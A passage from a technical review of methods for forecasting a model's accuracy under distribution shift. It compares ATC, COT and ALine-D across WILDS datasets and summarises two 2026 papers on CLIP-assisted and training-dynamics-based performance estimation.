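|---|---|---|---|---|
| RxRx1 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 6 of 10 |
| FMoW | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 4 of 10 |
| CivilComments | 0.81 | −0.35 | −0.85 | 2 of 9 |
| Amazon | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 2 of 9 |
| iWildCam | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0 of 10 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 2 of 10 |

ATC is the best of these three everywhere except Camelyon17, where the order reverses. COT probably does well there because half the patches at every hospital contain tumour, so a model that starts labelling nearly every patch as tumour at the new hospital is easy to detect. On iWildCam the mix of species changes from camera to camera, so a change in the mix of predicted labels may be correct.

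The agreement method tended to rank the Camelyon17 models in reverse, so picking its top-ranked model would probably be worse than picking at random. This can happen even though ALine-D's average error on that dataset is relatively small, because forecasts can be close to the models' typical accuracy and still put the models in the wrong order.

The benchmark doesn't include ranking models by ID accuracy among its ten methods, so it doesn't show whether the forecasts improve on that simple rule. On FMoW they could improve on it only a little, since ID accuracy already puts models in almost the right order.

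### Forecasting work from 2026

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, use a large image-text model, either CLIP or the similar SigLIP, to help forecast another model's accuracy. They rescale the image-text model's confidence to match that of the tested model, average the two models' predictions with more weight on the more confident one, and measure how well the tested model matches the average. They then use a threshold set on ID data to convert this measure into an accuracy forecast.

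Over 18 test sets, the CLIP version of Li and colleagues' method had an average error of 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the best earlier method they tried. FMoW is the only one of their datasets that also appears in WILDS, and the older ATC method did better on it, with an error of 2.3 points against 2.7 with SigLIP and 3.4 with CLIP. This is unsurprising, since CLIP recognises few categories of satellite image without further training. Li and colleagues did not compare their method with ALine.

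A forecast might be possible before any data from the new domain arrive. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, trained small networks on handwritten digits with an added coloured pixel that revealed the answer. A simple classifier using only measurements from training predicted with 74% accuracy (chance is 50%) whether performance on digits without the pixel was about to fall behind. Its accuracy dropped to 58% on networks with a different architecture.
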